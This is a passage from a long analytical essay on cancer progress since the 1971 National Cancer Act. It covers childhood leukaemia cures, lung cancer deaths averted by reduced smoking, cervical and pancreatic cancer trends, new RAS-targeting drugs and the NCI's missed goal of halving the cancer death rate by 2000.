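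The gains were steady and slow. Pui, Pei and colleagues (2010), in *Long-term results of St Jude Total Therapy Studies*, analysed 1,011 patients and estimated that the hospital cured about 75 per cent of those it treated in the 1980s and 80 per cent in the 1990s. In a trial that ran from 2000 to 2007, five-year survival reached 93.5 per cent among 498 children. None of them received the preventive brain radiation that had made the breakthrough possible, because better drug treatment had replaced it. Avoiding radiation mattered a lot to survivors. Barbara Bowles, who entered Study V at five, could not have children and later lost her bladder to a tumour. Smithsonian Magazine considers her treatment the likely cause of her health problems.

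Lead-time bias can't explain the rise in survival from almost no children to nine in ten, because doctors diagnose childhood ALL when the child falls ill, not through screening.

### Blinatumomab

Survival then stopped improving for about two decades, because doctors had pushed chemotherapy about as far as children could bear. The newest gains come from a different kind of drug, an antibody-based one called blinatumomab. One end attaches to CD19, a marker on the leukaemia cells, and the other to the patient's T cells, immune cells that then kill the leukaemia.

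*Blinatumomab in Standard-Risk B-Cell Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia in Children* (December 2024) reports a trial of 1,440 children with standard-risk disease and an average or higher chance of relapse within that group. After three years, 96.0 per cent of those who received chemotherapy and two cycles of blinatumomab were alive and free of disease, against 87.9 per cent of those who received chemotherapy alone. The difference was large enough that the trial's monitoring committee recommended ending randomisation early. According to the ASCO Post, the drug did little to prevent relapses confined to the brain and spinal fluid, a problem Pinkel's team had also faced in the 1960s.

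A larger change came in September 2026, with a trial that replaced chemotherapy instead of adding to it. It enrolled 709 children with high-risk ALL, and 358 of them received blinatumomab in place of two of the harshest rounds of drugs. CURE's *Swapping Chemo for Blincyto Helped More Kids With High-Risk Leukemia* (2026) gives the results after four years:

| | Blinatumomab | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
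| Alive with no relapse or other major event | 83% | 70.3% |
| Relapsed | 11.8% | 21.4% |
| Alive | 93.6% | 91% |
| Infections from treatment | 23.9% | 69.4% |
| Nervous system side effects | 12% | 3.2% |

The gap in overall survival is small, probably because doctors can rescue many of the children who relapse. More than 90 per cent already survive, so a new drug can save few more lives, and its main benefit may be to make the cure less damaging.

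Progress has been slower for some children with ALL. *Blinatumomab Added to Chemotherapy in Infant Lymphoblastic Leukemia* (van der Sluis, de Lorenzo and colleagues, 2023) reports that among babies whose leukaemia has a rearranged *KMT2A* gene, fewer than 40 per cent were free of relapse and other major events after three years, and that decades of stronger chemotherapy had not changed this. In a pilot study that added blinatumomab, 81.6 per cent were alive and free of disease after two years, which is encouraging but rests on a comparison with past patients. Survival is also much lower in poorer countries, where more children die of the treatment's side effects or stop it early.

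### Which year?

The candidates for a date of cure lie more than 40 years apart.

| Standard | When doctors treated the children | Position relative to the Act |
|---|---|---|
| First long-term survivors at St. Jude | 1962 to 1965 | 6 to 9 years before |
| First trial to cure about half | December 1967 to July 1968 | 3 years before |
| First large trial with 90% survival | 2000 to 2007 | 29 to 36 years after |
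| 90% survival routine in rich countries | Mid-2000s to mid-2010s | About 35 to 45 years after |

The last row is vague because the sources disagree. Hayashi and colleagues place the change in the past decade. *Integrating Blinatumomab in the Frontline Treatment in B-Cell Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia*, a 2025 review, reports that survival is above 90 per cent and has been flat for nearly two decades.

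It also takes time to learn that a child has been cured. Pinkel announced in 1970 that childhood leukaemia could "no longer be considered an incurable disease", less than three years after Study V began. Alvin Mauer, a prominent specialist in Cincinnati, wrote to him and accused him of deceiving people, then visited Memphis, looked at the charts and changed his mind. Most specialists had accepted the result by 1973. Bowles's doctors waited until 1980 to tell her that she was cured.

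If a forecaster needs a single year, 1968 is the best choice. Long-term survivors were rare before Study V, and afterwards other hospitals could copy the treatment and get similar results. But half the children still died, so a parent in 1968 could reasonably have objected to calling the disease cured.

By that date, the cure came before the Act. Farber's remissions, the idea of combining drugs, the treatment of the brain and most of the drugs were in place by the end of the 1960s, and doctors still use vincristine, methotrexate and mercaptopurine today. Two months before Nixon signed the Act, the British paper *Treatment of Acute Lymphoblastic Leukaemia* (1971) reported full remission in 93 per cent of 191 patients. The earlier, smaller federal effort deserves some of the credit. The National Library of Medicine notes that Congress, persuaded by Farber, directed $3 million to chemotherapy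 in 1954, and Freireich devised VAMP at the NCI. The Act may deserve some credit for the later rise from half of children saved to nine in ten, which was nearly as large a gain as the first breakthrough, but German researchers also contributed a good part of that.

### Other leukaemias and other early cures

Leukaemia is several diseases. Before 1950 doctors treated the acute leukaemias of childhood as one, but about a fifth of cases are acute myeloid leukaemia, which doctors now cure in only about 70 per cent of children. Chronic myeloid leukaemia is mostly a disease of adults. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford, working in Philadelphia, noticed an abnormally small chromosome in patients' cells. In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that two chromosomes had swapped pieces. The swap fuses two genes, and the fused gene makes an enzyme that keeps the cells dividing. Because this one defect drives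 the disease, a single drug can be enough. US regulators approved imatinib, which blocks the enzyme, in 2001, 41 years after Nowell and Hungerford's discovery. Most patients can now live for decades with a disease that used to be fatal, but the drug is not quite a cure, and many have to keep taking it.

Some cases of ALL have the same "Philadelphia chromosome", and treating them has taken more than imatinib alone. *Phase 3 data demonstrate superiority of ponatinib, blinatumomab over imatinib, chemotherapy* (Daly, 2026) describes a trial of 236 patients with a median age of 55. After two years, 86 per cent of those on blinatumomab and ponatinib, a newer drug that targets the same enzyme, had avoided relapse and other major events, compared with 67 per cent of those on imatinib and chemotherapy.

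Combination chemotherapy also cured two cancers that often affect young adults. In Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymph system, nitrogen mustard had produced brief remissions in the 1940s. Vincent DeVita's team at the NCI combined it with three other drugs and reported in 1970 that about four in five patients with advanced disease had gone into complete remission, many of them permanently. The cure for testicular cancer came after the Act. In 1974 Lawrence Einhorn, at Indiana University, began adding the platinum compound cisplatin to two older drugs, and about 70 per cent of men with advanced disease went into complete remission.

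### Why most adult tumours did not follow

Combination chemotherapy works against testicular cancer, which forms solid tumours, so solidity alone cannot explain why it failed against other cancers. A better explanation is that combining drugs works when each is already powerful. Just two drugs, vincristine and prednisone, put more than 80 per cent of children with ALL into remission. In most common adult cancers, the drugs of the 1960s and 1970s shrank some tumours for a while and rarely made them disappear. Combining three such drugs still gave a weak treatment, and their side effects added up.

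Adult tumours have also usually had decades to accumulate genetic changes, so they are more likely to contain cells that resist several drugs at once. Many of their cells divide slowly, which protects them from drugs that attack dividing cells. Parts of a large tumour have a poor blood supply, so less of the drug reaches them. Patients are older and cannot tolerate the treatment Pinkel gave to five-year-olds. Even within ALL, children in the 1950s responded better than adults. It is hard to say how much each factor contributes.

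The method carried over in part. Combinations of drugs can prevent some relapses when a surgeon has removed a breast tumour and only scattered cells remain. The results are much worse once a common adult cancer has spread. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) puts five-year relative survival for metastatic lung cancer at 10 per cent, up from 2 per cent in the mid-1990s. Before the 1960s, according to the National Cancer Institute, about 10 per cent of children with ALL were alive and free of cancer after five years.

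## Lung cancer, where most of the gain came from less smoking

Lung cancer is projected to kill about 125,000 Americans in 2026, more than colorectal and pancreatic cancer combined (*Cancer statistics, 2026*). But the death rate among men fell 62 per cent from its peak in 1990 to 2023, and the rate among women fell 38 per cent from its peak in 2002 to 2023. Islami, Nargis and colleagues (2025), in *Averted lung cancer deaths due to reductions in cigarette smoking*, estimate that lung cancer accounts for about half of all the cancer deaths the United States avoided between 1970 and 2022. Unlike childhood leukaemia, lung cancer still kills most of the people who get it. Deaths fell mainly because people stopped smoking or never started, so fewer of them developed the disease.

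### Why deaths kept rising after smoking fell

Few doctors saw a case of lung cancer before 1900. Factory-made cigarettes made the disease common, and by 1954 scientists considered the link to smoking proven, according to *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*. Epidemiologists had found that lung cancer patients were much more likely to smoke than other people. They also followed healthy smokers and non-smokers over time, and found that smoking 35 cigarettes a day made a person 40 times as likely to die of lung cancer. The US Surgeon General officially called smoking a cause of the disease in 1964.

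About 42 per cent of American adults smoked at that time. The rate had fallen to 11 per cent by 2023 and fell to 9.9 per cent in 2024, the first time it had been below 10 (King 2026, *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Rate Falls to Historic Low*). A preliminary survey result for 2025 is 9 per cent. Fortune (2026) attributes the decline to cigarette taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, public education and growing social disapproval. Islami and colleagues think taxes have worked best, though in 2024 they ranged from 17 cents a pack in Missouri to $5.35 in New York.

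Smoking among men peaked in the 1950s, but their lung cancer deaths rose until 1990, because smoke damages the DNA of lung cells over many years and most of the resulting cancers appear late in life. A man who died of lung cancer at 70 in 1990 had probably started smoking before the end of the Second World War. Men who were 25 when the Surgeon General's report came out, and decided because of it never to smoke, were only 51 in 1990, too young to have much effect on the national death rate.

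Death rates by age fit this explanation. Islami and colleagues found that rates were already falling in 1970 among men under 45. They began to fall in 1978 among men aged 50 to 54, and the overall rate for men began to fall only when the declines among younger men outweighed the increases among older ones. Women took up smoking in large numbers later than men and were slower to quit. Among women aged 50 to 54, the decline began in 1990, twelve years later than among men of that age.

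Roughly 35 to 40 years passed between the peak in smoking and the peak in deaths, for both men and women. Anyone who judged the campaign against smoking by male death rates in 1985 would have concluded that it was failing. *Why Cancer Diagnoses Rise as Deaths Fall* (Siegel, 2026) gives a shorter delay. Siegel, an epidemiologist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), says the drop in smoking since 2001 took two decades to produce the recent fall in deaths, but cautions that such lags are hard to determine. Two decades is probably too short for the full effect, since many people who escaped lung cancer in the past 20 years had quit smoking, or decided not to start, well before 2001.

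### The latest figures

The newest national figures come from the Annual Report to the Nation on the Status of Cancer, which the CDC, the NCI and two other organisations published in September 2026. Attobrah (2026), in *Annual Report to the Nation*, gives these results for lung cancer:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate, 2004 to 2023 | Down 52% | Down 37% |
| Rate of new cases, 2003 to 2022 | Down 38% | Down 15% |
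| Share found at an early, localised stage | Up from 16% to 27% | Up from 19% to 33% |

The 52 per cent fall here differs from the 62 per cent fall since 1990 because they start from different years. Together they imply that the male death rate fell by only about a fifth in the 14 years after its 1990 peak, then by more than half in the next 19. From 2014 to 2023 the death rate fell by 4.7 per cent a year among men and 3.5 per cent a year among women, according to *Cancer statistics, 2026*.

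Deaths have also fallen faster than new cases, which suggests that less smoking does not explain the whole decline. If women's death rate had fallen only as fast as their rate of new cases, it would have dropped by about 15 per cent instead of 37. The comparison probably understates the effect of smoking, because doctors now do more chest scans and find small tumours they would once have missed, which raises the number of recorded cases. Even so, a gap that large is hard to explain without earlier diagnosis, better treatment or both.

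### How much of the decline is due to smoking

Islami and colleagues estimated how many Americans would have died of lung cancer if smoking had not declined. For some age groups they assumed the death rate would have stayed at its peak, and for others they extended the earlier upward trend. After subtracting the actual deaths, they estimated that 3.86 million deaths were avoided between 1970 and 2022.

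The total depends heavily on what one assumes about women. The main estimate assumes that without anti-smoking measures, women would have kept taking up cigarettes and their death rates would have climbed as high as men's. When the researchers instead held every group at the highest rate it actually reached, the estimate for women fell from 1.61 million to 470,000, and the total fell to 2.17 million. The estimate for men changed less, from 2.25 million to 1.70 million.

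The National Cancer Institute's *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors* (2024) reports an estimate that Americans avoided 3.45 million lung cancer deaths between 1975 and 2020, 98 per cent of them through tobacco control. The researchers did not measure the effect of treatment separately. They reasoned that because new cases and deaths fell at about the same pace until around 2013, the gain must have come from fewer people getting the disease. Other causes, such as asbestos and radon, account for at most 15 per cent of lung cancer deaths, too few to explain a drop of this size. A separate modelling study reached a similar answer by reconstructing how much people had smoked.

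Less smoking therefore explains nearly all the gain up to about 2013, but a smaller share of the gain since. *Lung cancer statistics, 2023* found that over the five most recent years, men's death rate fell by 5.0 per cent a year and their rate of new cases by 2.6 per cent. For women, the figures were 4.3 and 1.1 per cent.

The gain has also been uneven. Lung cancer death rates are about five times as high among people with a high school education or less as among college graduates, and smoking rates differ by about the same factor.

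### What scans and drugs have added

A low-dose CT scan can show a lung tumour before it causes symptoms. Such scans raise survival rates through lead-time bias, so the useful evidence comes from trials that count deaths. The NCI's National Lung Screening Trial, which reported its main results in 2011, randomised more than 53,000 current and former heavy smokers to either a CT scan or a chest X-ray every year for three years. About 20 per cent fewer people died of lung cancer in the CT group than in the X-ray group. *Cancer statistics, 2026* puts the reduction at between 16 and 24 per cent for people at high risk.

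US guidelines now recommend a yearly scan for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. Only about 18 per cent of them had one in 2022, and about the same share were up to date in 2024. The 2022 share ranged from 10 to 31 per cent across states and was generally lower in the South, where lung cancer kills the most people.

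Low uptake greatly reduces the benefit of screening. *Population impact of lung cancer screening in the United States* projected that by 2030 screening would prevent about 17 per cent of lung cancer deaths among people who had at least one scan, but only 3.5 per cent among all the current and former smokers in its model. Another modelling study, *Estimated US Cancer Deaths Prevented*, found that raising uptake by ten percentage points would prevent 226 lung cancer deaths over the lifetimes of 100,000 eligible people. That would rise to 309 if clinics also helped the newly screened smokers quit and 15 per cent succeeded.

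Treatment has improved more recently. Before 2014 it mostly relieved symptoms, according to *Estimation of cancer deaths averted from prevention, screening and treatment efforts* (2024). Since then more patients have received targeted drugs, which block the product of a particular mutated gene, as gefitinib does, or immunotherapy, which helps the patient's own T cells attack the tumour. *Cancer statistics, 2026* compares five-year relative survival for people diagnosed in the mid-1990s and in 2015 to 2021:

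| Spread at diagnosis | Mid-1990s | 2015 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Confined to the lung | 48% | 65% |
| Spread nearby | 20% | 37% |
| Metastatic | 2% | 10% |

Comparing patients at the same stage removes some of the distortion from earlier diagnosis, but not all. Better scans can reveal small metastases that doctors would once have missed, and patients who have them are then counted in the metastatic group. They live longer than most patients in that group but not as long as most in the group they left, so average survival rises in both. Still, the death rates confirm that some of the gain is real.

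Before rounding, the five-year survival rate for metastatic lung cancer is a little over four times what it was in the mid-1990s, but about nine in ten of these patients still die within five years. Targeted drugs help only people whose tumours have the right mutation, and doctors often don't look for one. CURE reported on 8,259 rural patients with advanced disease, diagnosed between 2014 and 2019 and covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Only 36 per cent had their tumours' genes tested. Islami and colleagues cite an estimate that better treatment prevented about 60,000 lung cancer deaths between 1970 and 2020, far fewer than the millions prevented by less smoking.

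### Whether prevention counts, and who deserves the credit

People who avoid lung cancer by quitting smoking have not been cured of it. If the promise of 1971 was a cure, as in Lasker's advertisement and Nixon's State of the Union address, then lung cancer remains mostly unconquered. The Act set a broader aim, which included prevention.

The Act's standard seems the better one, because avoiding lung cancer is better than surviving it, and each death avoided added almost 20 years of life on average. But the campaigners of 1971 had argued that people were already dying and could not wait, and less smoking did little for anyone who already had a tumour. A forecaster who counts falling death rates as success is counting a different achievement from the one the public was told to expect.

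The 1971 programme also has a weak claim to most of the gain. Scientists had established the link with smoking 17 years before the Act, the Surgeon General had publicised it seven years before, and smoking among men was already falling. The main tools for reducing smoking were taxes, smoking bans and public education, which did not need new discoveries about cancer cells. *Temporal Trends in Lung Cancer Mortality Across 48 Countries* dates the peak in male lung cancer deaths to 1975 in England and Wales and 1982 in Germany, which did not have the Act, and to 1990 in the United States.

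The programme has a stronger claim to credit for the scans and the drugs than for the fall in smoking. The NCI paid for the screening trial, and *Cancer statistics, 2026* credits decades of basic research for the recent improvement in survival. The programme's prevention work may also have helped to reduce smoking, though it is hard to say by how much. Most of the fall in lung cancer deaths would probably have happened without the programme. This matters for a reference class because progress toward a goal can come from causes that have little to do with the project a forecaster is timing.

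### Cervical cancer and a finish line

Prevention also accounts for most of the progress against cervical cancer. Almost all cases come from long-lasting infection with human papillomavirus (HPV), which first causes abnormal growths that are not yet cancerous. Doctors can find these with a Pap smear or an HPV test and remove them. The National Cancer Institute reports that screening prevented about 160,000 of the 370,000 American deaths from cervical cancer that would otherwise have occurred between 1975 and 2020.

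Five-year survival for cervical cancer shows none of this. It was 69 per cent for women diagnosed in the mid-1970s, 73 per cent in the mid-1990s and 68 per cent in 2015 to 2021. Lung scans can make survival look better than it is because they add patients whose tumours doctors caught early. Cervical screening, by contrast, removes patients from the count, since it leaves out women whose growths never become cancer. Those who remain are probably more likely to have missed screening or to have fast-growing tumours.

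The HPV vaccine goes further by preventing the infection. It was too new to affect the American total up to 2020, but cervical cancer has since been far less common in England and Sweden among women vaccinated as girls. About half of US cases occur at 50 or older, and many American women now in their fifties and sixties were too old for the vaccine when it arrived in 2006. Its full effect will therefore take decades to appear, as the effect of less smoking did.

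In 2020 the World Health Organization defined elimination of cervical cancer as fewer than 4 new cases per 100,000 women a year. A country can therefore name the year it reached elimination, even though some cases still occur.

The 13,490 cases projected in the United States for 2026 come to nearly 8 per 100,000 women, about twice the threshold, although a figure adjusted for age would differ somewhat. According to the national data published in 2026, the rate of new cases fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1998 and 2003, but was flat overall between 2013 and 2022. From 2016 it fell by 0.7 per cent a year. The rate would halve in about 18 years at the earlier pace and in about a century at the recent one. Vaccination should speed up the decline as protected women grow older.

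Even when a threshold is clear, people still have to choose which groups must meet it. Compared with white women, Native American women die of cervical cancer at about twice the rate, and Pacific Islander women at two and a half to three times the rate. The country as a whole could reach the threshold years before either group does.

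## Pancreatic cancer, where survival barely moved for decades

Pancreatic cancer has the lowest survival rate of any major cancer in *Cancer statistics, 2026*. Five-year relative survival in the United States was 3 per cent for people diagnosed in 1975 to 1977, 4 per cent for 1995 to 1997 and 13 per cent for 2015 to 2021. The disease will kill about 52,740 Americans in 2026, more than any cancer except lung and colorectal. Smoking roughly doubles the risk of getting it, but incidence has risen by about 1 per cent a year since the late 1990s, despite the fall in smoking that greatly reduced lung cancer.

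### How much of the gain is real

Most of the rise in survival came after 2000. SEER, the NCI's network of cancer registries, puts five-year survival at 5.1 per cent for diagnoses in 1999 to 2001, 7.7 per cent for 2005 to 2009 and 10.5 per cent for 2010 to 2016. But some of the gain comes from doctors finding a different mix of tumours.

About nine in ten pancreatic cancers are exocrine tumours, which start in the tissue that makes digestive enzymes. Nearly all of these are ductal adenocarcinomas, which are what people usually mean by pancreatic cancer. Most of the rest are neuroendocrine tumours, which start in hormone-producing cells and are usually much less aggressive. The American Cancer Society's *2026 cancer facts and figures* (2026) puts five-year survival at 8 per cent for exocrine tumours and 72 per cent for neuroendocrine ones.

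Doctors often find neuroendocrine tumours on scans done for something else. *Determinants of incidence trends in pancreatic neuroendocrine neoplasms* (Lamberti, Andrini and colleagues, 2026) reports that recorded cases rose from 0.21 per 100,000 Americans in 1975 to 1.58 in 2021. The median tumour at diagnosis also shrank by about 0.7 millimetres a year, which is consistent with better scans catching them sooner. *Cancer statistics, 2026* reports that their share of all pancreatic cancers grew from 4 to 10 per cent after the mid-1990s. If the share had stayed at 4 per cent, and neuroendocrine and other pancreatic tumours had today's survival rates, overall survival would be about 10.5 per cent instead of 13. The changing mix therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the gain in survival.

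The figures for ductal cancer alone are worse. *Unraveling the Burden of Pancreatic Cancer in the 21st Century* describes a study of patients diagnosed between 1975 and 2011, whose five-year survival rose from 0.9 to 4.2 per cent. It rose from 1.5 to 17.4 per cent among those who had surgery to remove the tumour, but only from 0.8 to 0.9 per cent among those who did not. Fewer than one patient in five is a candidate for surgery, so survival barely changed for most patients over those 36 years.

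The death rate, which is the safer guide, hasn't improved. It rose by about 0.3 per cent a year from the mid-1990s and levelled off only in the last few years of data. Progress in northern Europe was similarly slow. *Recent survival trends in the most fatal cancers in the Nordic countries* (Hemminki, Zitricky and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain in five-year survival up to 2013 at about one percentage point every five years. Between 2014–2018 and 2019–2023, one-year survival rose by about seven points in Norway, but none of the four countries studied had a statistically significant gain in five-year survival.

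### Why it is hard to treat

Early pancreatic tumours rarely cause symptoms. By the time a patient has jaundice, stomach pain or unexplained weight loss, the cancer has usually spread too far beyond the pancreas for a surgeon to remove all of it. No test is good enough to screen the general population, although yearly scans may help people with a strong family history. Even among the 17 per cent of patients whose cancer still appears confined to the pancreas, only 44 per cent survive five years, probably because many already have tumour cells elsewhere that scans cannot detect.

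Dense, scar-like tissue surrounds the cancer cells and often makes up most of the tumour. It squeezes the blood vessels, so less of a drug gets in, and it may keep immune cells out. Researchers designed an enzyme, pegvorhyaluronidase alfa, to break down one component of this tissue, but it did not help patients live longer in a phase 3 trial, the large comparison with standard treatment that usually comes before approval. *Equipoise lost in pancreatic cancer* (Vora and Bates, 2026) lists three more drugs that failed in phase 3: napabucasin, devimistat and ibrutinib. Researchers had expected all four to beat standard treatment.

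That left chemotherapy, where trials published in 2011 and 2013 established the two combinations that most patients with metastatic disease still receive first. Soff and O'Reilly (2026), in *Pancreatic cancer*, put median survival on these combinations at under a year, while Vora and Bates put it at just over 15 months.

### A known cause and no drug

More than 90 per cent of ductal tumours have a mutation in the gene *KRAS*. The protein it makes belongs to a small family called RAS and works as a switch. It is off when it holds a molecule called GDP and on when it holds a related one, GTP. When on, it signals the cell to grow and divide, and the mutations leave it stuck on.

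Researchers found mutated *RAS* genes in human cancers in the early 1980s, and by the end of that decade they knew that most pancreatic tumours had a *KRAS* mutation. Nearly every patient shared a known cause, which is rare in common adult cancers. But for almost 40 years nobody could turn this knowledge into a treatment, and KRAS became the standard example of an "undruggable" target. Most drugs work by binding to a pocket on a protein's surface, and RAS is close to a smooth ball. Its one obvious pocket already holds GTP, which binds so tightly that a drug is unlikely to displace it.

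Most *KRAS* mutations in cancer change the protein's twelfth building block, and each variant is named after the replacement. The first successful approach to targeting the protein relied on a variant called G12C, in which the replacement happens to be cysteine. Cysteine contains a reactive sulphur atom that a drug can bond to permanently. In 2013 Kevan Shokat's laboratory in San Francisco showed that compounds attached to this cysteine could open a pocket next to it. The US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first drug that works this way, sotorasib, in 2021.

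The approval was for lung cancer, where G12C is fairly common. In the pancreas, about 40 per cent of tumours have the G12D variant, 30 per cent G12V and 15 per cent G12R. Only 1 to 2 per cent have G12C, which amounts to around a thousand American patients a year. In one trial of 38 such patients, sotorasib shrank tumours in 21 per cent, but median survival for the whole group was 6.9 months.

### Daraxonrasib

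Daraxonrasib, from the Californian company Revolution Medicines, gets round the smooth surface by first attaching to cyclophilin A, a protein that cells make in large amounts. Inside the cell, the two form a combined surface that can grip RAS in its "on" state and stop it passing on the signal to grow. The grip does not depend on a particular mutation, so the drug works on many variants. It also blocks normal RAS, which probably explains some of its side effects. Wahner (2026) reports in *Daraxonrasib's Expanding Reach Signals a New Phase of RAS Inhibition* that 85 per cent of patients had a rash, 58 per cent diarrhoea and 53 per cent mouth sores.

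The main evidence comes from a phase 3 trial called RASolute 302, which Revolution Medicines funded. Between October 2024 and November 2025 it enrolled 500 people with metastatic ductal cancer who had already had one round of treatment, and randomised them to daraxonrasib or to chemotherapy chosen by their doctors. *Daraxonrasib or Chemotherapy in Previously Treated Metastatic Pancreatic Cancer* (2026) reports a median survival of 13.2 months on the drug and 6.7 months on chemotherapy. The hazard ratio was 0.40, so at any given time patients on the drug were dying at about 40 per cent of the rate of those on chemotherapy. According to the National Cancer Institute, the researchers had planned the trial around a ratio of 0.70. Side effects led 1.2 per cent of patients to stop taking daraxonrasib and 11.2 per cent to stop chemotherapy.

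Earlier and smaller trials tested other RAS drugs in patients who had also had previous treatment:

| Drug | RAS forms blocked | Patients | Tumours shrank | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotorasib | G12C | 38 | 21% | 6.9 months |
| Adagrasib | G12C | 21 | 33% | 8.0 months |
| Setidegrasib | G12D | 21 | 24% | 10.3 months |
| Daraxonrasib (RASolute 302) | Most variants and normal RAS | 248 | 32% | 13.2 months |
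| Chemotherapy (RASolute 302) | None | 252 | 11% | 6.7 months |

Only the last two rows come from a randomised comparison. The others come from studies with no control group, and many of the patients on setidegrasib had already received two treatments, so the table can't be used to rank the drugs.

Vora and Bates think the results of RASolute 302 are less precise than reported. Patients knew which treatment they were getting, and by then word had spread that the new drug worked. Of the 252 people assigned to chemotherapy, 38 never started it, and another 69 stopped before their cancer had measurably grown. This makes it hard to interpret the figures for how long the drug holds back the cancer (7.2 months, against 3.6 with chemotherapy). Survival is a more reliable measure, but researchers had followed the typical patient for only 8.5 months when they calculated a median survival of 13.2 months.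 Vora and Bates call that number "an encouraging, early signal rather than a finalized fact".

The criticism is fair, but it probably won't change the conclusion. The plausible range for survival starts at 10 months with daraxonrasib and ends at 8 months with chemotherapy. An earlier trial also supports the conclusion, with a median survival of 13.1 months after 17 months of follow-up according to the review *Daraxonrasib*, though only 26 patients in that group had received the dose now in use. Missed chemotherapy could have shortened some lives in the control group, but second-round chemotherapy helps so little that this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than six months.

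The FDA approved daraxonrasib on 26 August 2026, six and a half months before its deadline, for adults with metastatic pancreatic cancer who have already had treatment or are not candidates for combination chemotherapy. Kret (2026), in *Daraxonrasib Gains EC Approval in Previously Treated Metastatic Pancreatic Cancer*, reported in November that the European Commission had also approved it for previously treated patients, whether or not doctors have identified a RAS mutation.

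### Earlier treatment and rival drugs

Doctors now want to give these drugs before chemotherapy has failed. EORTC's *Metastatic pancreatic cancer responds well to initial treatment* (2026) announced results from an early trial in Barcelona in November. Sixty-one people with untreated metastatic cancer received daraxonrasib with chemotherapy, and tumours shrank in 60.7 per cent of them. According to CURE's *Rasonque Plus Chemo Shows Lasting Responses in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026), which uses the drug's brand name, the median patient went 12.8 months before the cancer grew, and an estimated 76.6 per cent were alive after a year.

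A rival combination of the same chemotherapy and HRS-4642, which blocks only G12D, did about as well. Among 30 people with that variant, 63.3 per cent responded and 83.3 per cent were alive after a year. Neither trial had a control group, and patients fit enough to join an early trial tend to live longer than average. It is still good news for patients that several drugs target G12D in different ways. Setidegrasib, for example, makes the cell destroy the faulty protein instead of blocking it.

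Three phase 3 trials should give firmer answers:

- RASolute 303 plans to enrol about 900 people with untreated metastatic cancer and compare daraxonrasib, daraxonrasib with chemotherapy, and chemotherapy alone.
- RASolute 304 plans to give daraxonrasib to patients who have had successful surgery, and to compare them with others who are only monitored. It needs about 500 people.
- RASolute 305 will test zoldonrasib, a G12D drug, by adding either it or a placebo to the first round of chemotherapy in about 670 people.

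Drug resistance is the main obstacle. Soff and O'Reilly report that 59 per cent of pancreatic cancer patients treated with daraxonrasib developed new genetic changes in the RAS pathway. Researchers are responding by combining drugs, much as leukaemia doctors did in the 1960s. When they added vopimetostat, which blocks an enzyme that some of these tumours depend on, to daraxonrasib, tumours shrank in 92 per cent of patients, but there were only 12.

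### Forecasting from a known cause and a flat line

In 1971 Spiegelman compared an all-out effort against cancer to a moon landing without Newton's laws. His comparison suggests that once scientists understood a cancer, treating it would be mostly engineering, with a timetable someone could estimate. Pancreatic cancer is a counterexample. Biologists knew its main driver by the late 1980s, but the first drug to block it in most patients arrived almost 40 years later. Imatinib, by contrast, reached patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia less than 20 years after researchers identified the fused gene behind the disease, because that gene makes an enzyme with a pocket a drug can fill. Nobody could have predicted this difference just from knowing that each gene drove its cancer, because it depended on the shape of the proteins and on chemistry that nobody had invented yet.

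A forecaster extrapolating from the survival record in 2017 would have erred in the opposite direction, predicting another decade of small gains. RAS drugs had a worse record, with no approvals after 35 years of work. In October 2018 Revolution Medicines bought Warp Drive Bio and began the laboratory work that led to daraxonrasib. The first patient took the drug in June 2022, and approval came four years later. According to Vora and Bates, drugs usually take more than eight years to go from the laboratory to approval, and only about one in five that enter human trials is approved.

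The public had some warning, since Revolution Medicines mentioned shrinking pancreatic tumours in a press release in February 2023, three and a half years before approval. But pegvorhyaluronidase alfa and the others had also looked promising before they failed. A long period with little progress is only weak evidence that no advance is coming. However, daraxonrasib is one case, and it stands out because the drug worked, so it isn't good evidence that such periods usually end soon.

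August 2026 did not bring a cure either. Half the patients on daraxonrasib saw their cancer grow again, or died, within about seven months. Farber's remissions in 1947 were also temporary, and doctors needed another 20 years and several more drugs to cure half the children with leukaemia. Even if the new drugs do much better, their effect on five-year survival will not be clear until the 2030s, because the survival rates published in 2026 only cover people diagnosed up to 2021.

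## Deadlines set after 1971

The 1976 date passed without a cure, and the National Cancer Act had set no deadline. Cancer officials and charities kept naming new dates. Most of the later targets are for a percentage fall in the death rate by a given year, so anyone can check them against the national statistics.

### Half the death rate by 2000

In 1984 the NCI, under its director Vincent DeVita, set out to cut the cancer death rate by 50 per cent by 2000. The base year was 1980, when cancer killed 168 in every 100,000 Americans after adjusting for age, so the target was 84. *NCI Details How Year 2000 Goal Can Be Reached*, an article in the cancer policy newsletter The Cancer Letter, reports that if the rate stayed at its 1980 level, a larger and older population would suffer 575,000 cancer deaths in 2000. Halving the rate would save 288,000 lives a year.

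The NCI expected 30 of the 50 percentage points to come from better treatment, 15 from less smoking and 5 from healthier diets. The treatment estimate assumed that doctors everywhere would give the best care already available, as Farber had urged in 1971, and it assumed no new discoveries. Peter Greenwald, who ran cancer prevention at the NCI, said the doubters reminded him of people who had advised in the late 1960s against a big push.

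In 1986, DeVita's *The Next Fifteen Years* restated the goal as a plan to "reduce the cancer mortality rate by half from the 1980 level". By then he expected existing treatments to supply only 10 to 15 percentage points of the 50 percent cut, and advances he could foresee to supply another 10. Less smoking would supply 15 and screening 3. These add up to between 38 and 43, so diet would have had to supply at least 7, although researchers were still testing whether changing people's diets prevented cancer. The estimates for each part had changed a lot in two years while the total had stayed at 50, which suggests that the NCI picked the total first.

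The baseline for the target also changed. The Cancer Letter's *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report* quotes a 1985 plan in which the NCI promised "a 50 per cent reduction in the projected cancer mortality rate". Planners expected lung cancer to push the rate up, so halving the projected rate would have been easier than halving the 1980 rate.

Neither version came close. The yearly death rates in Weir and colleagues show what happened between 1980 and 2000:

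| | Change in death rate, 1980 to 2000 |
|---|---|
| White men | Down 8% |
| Black men | Down 4% |
| White women | Up 1% |
| Black women | Up 2% |

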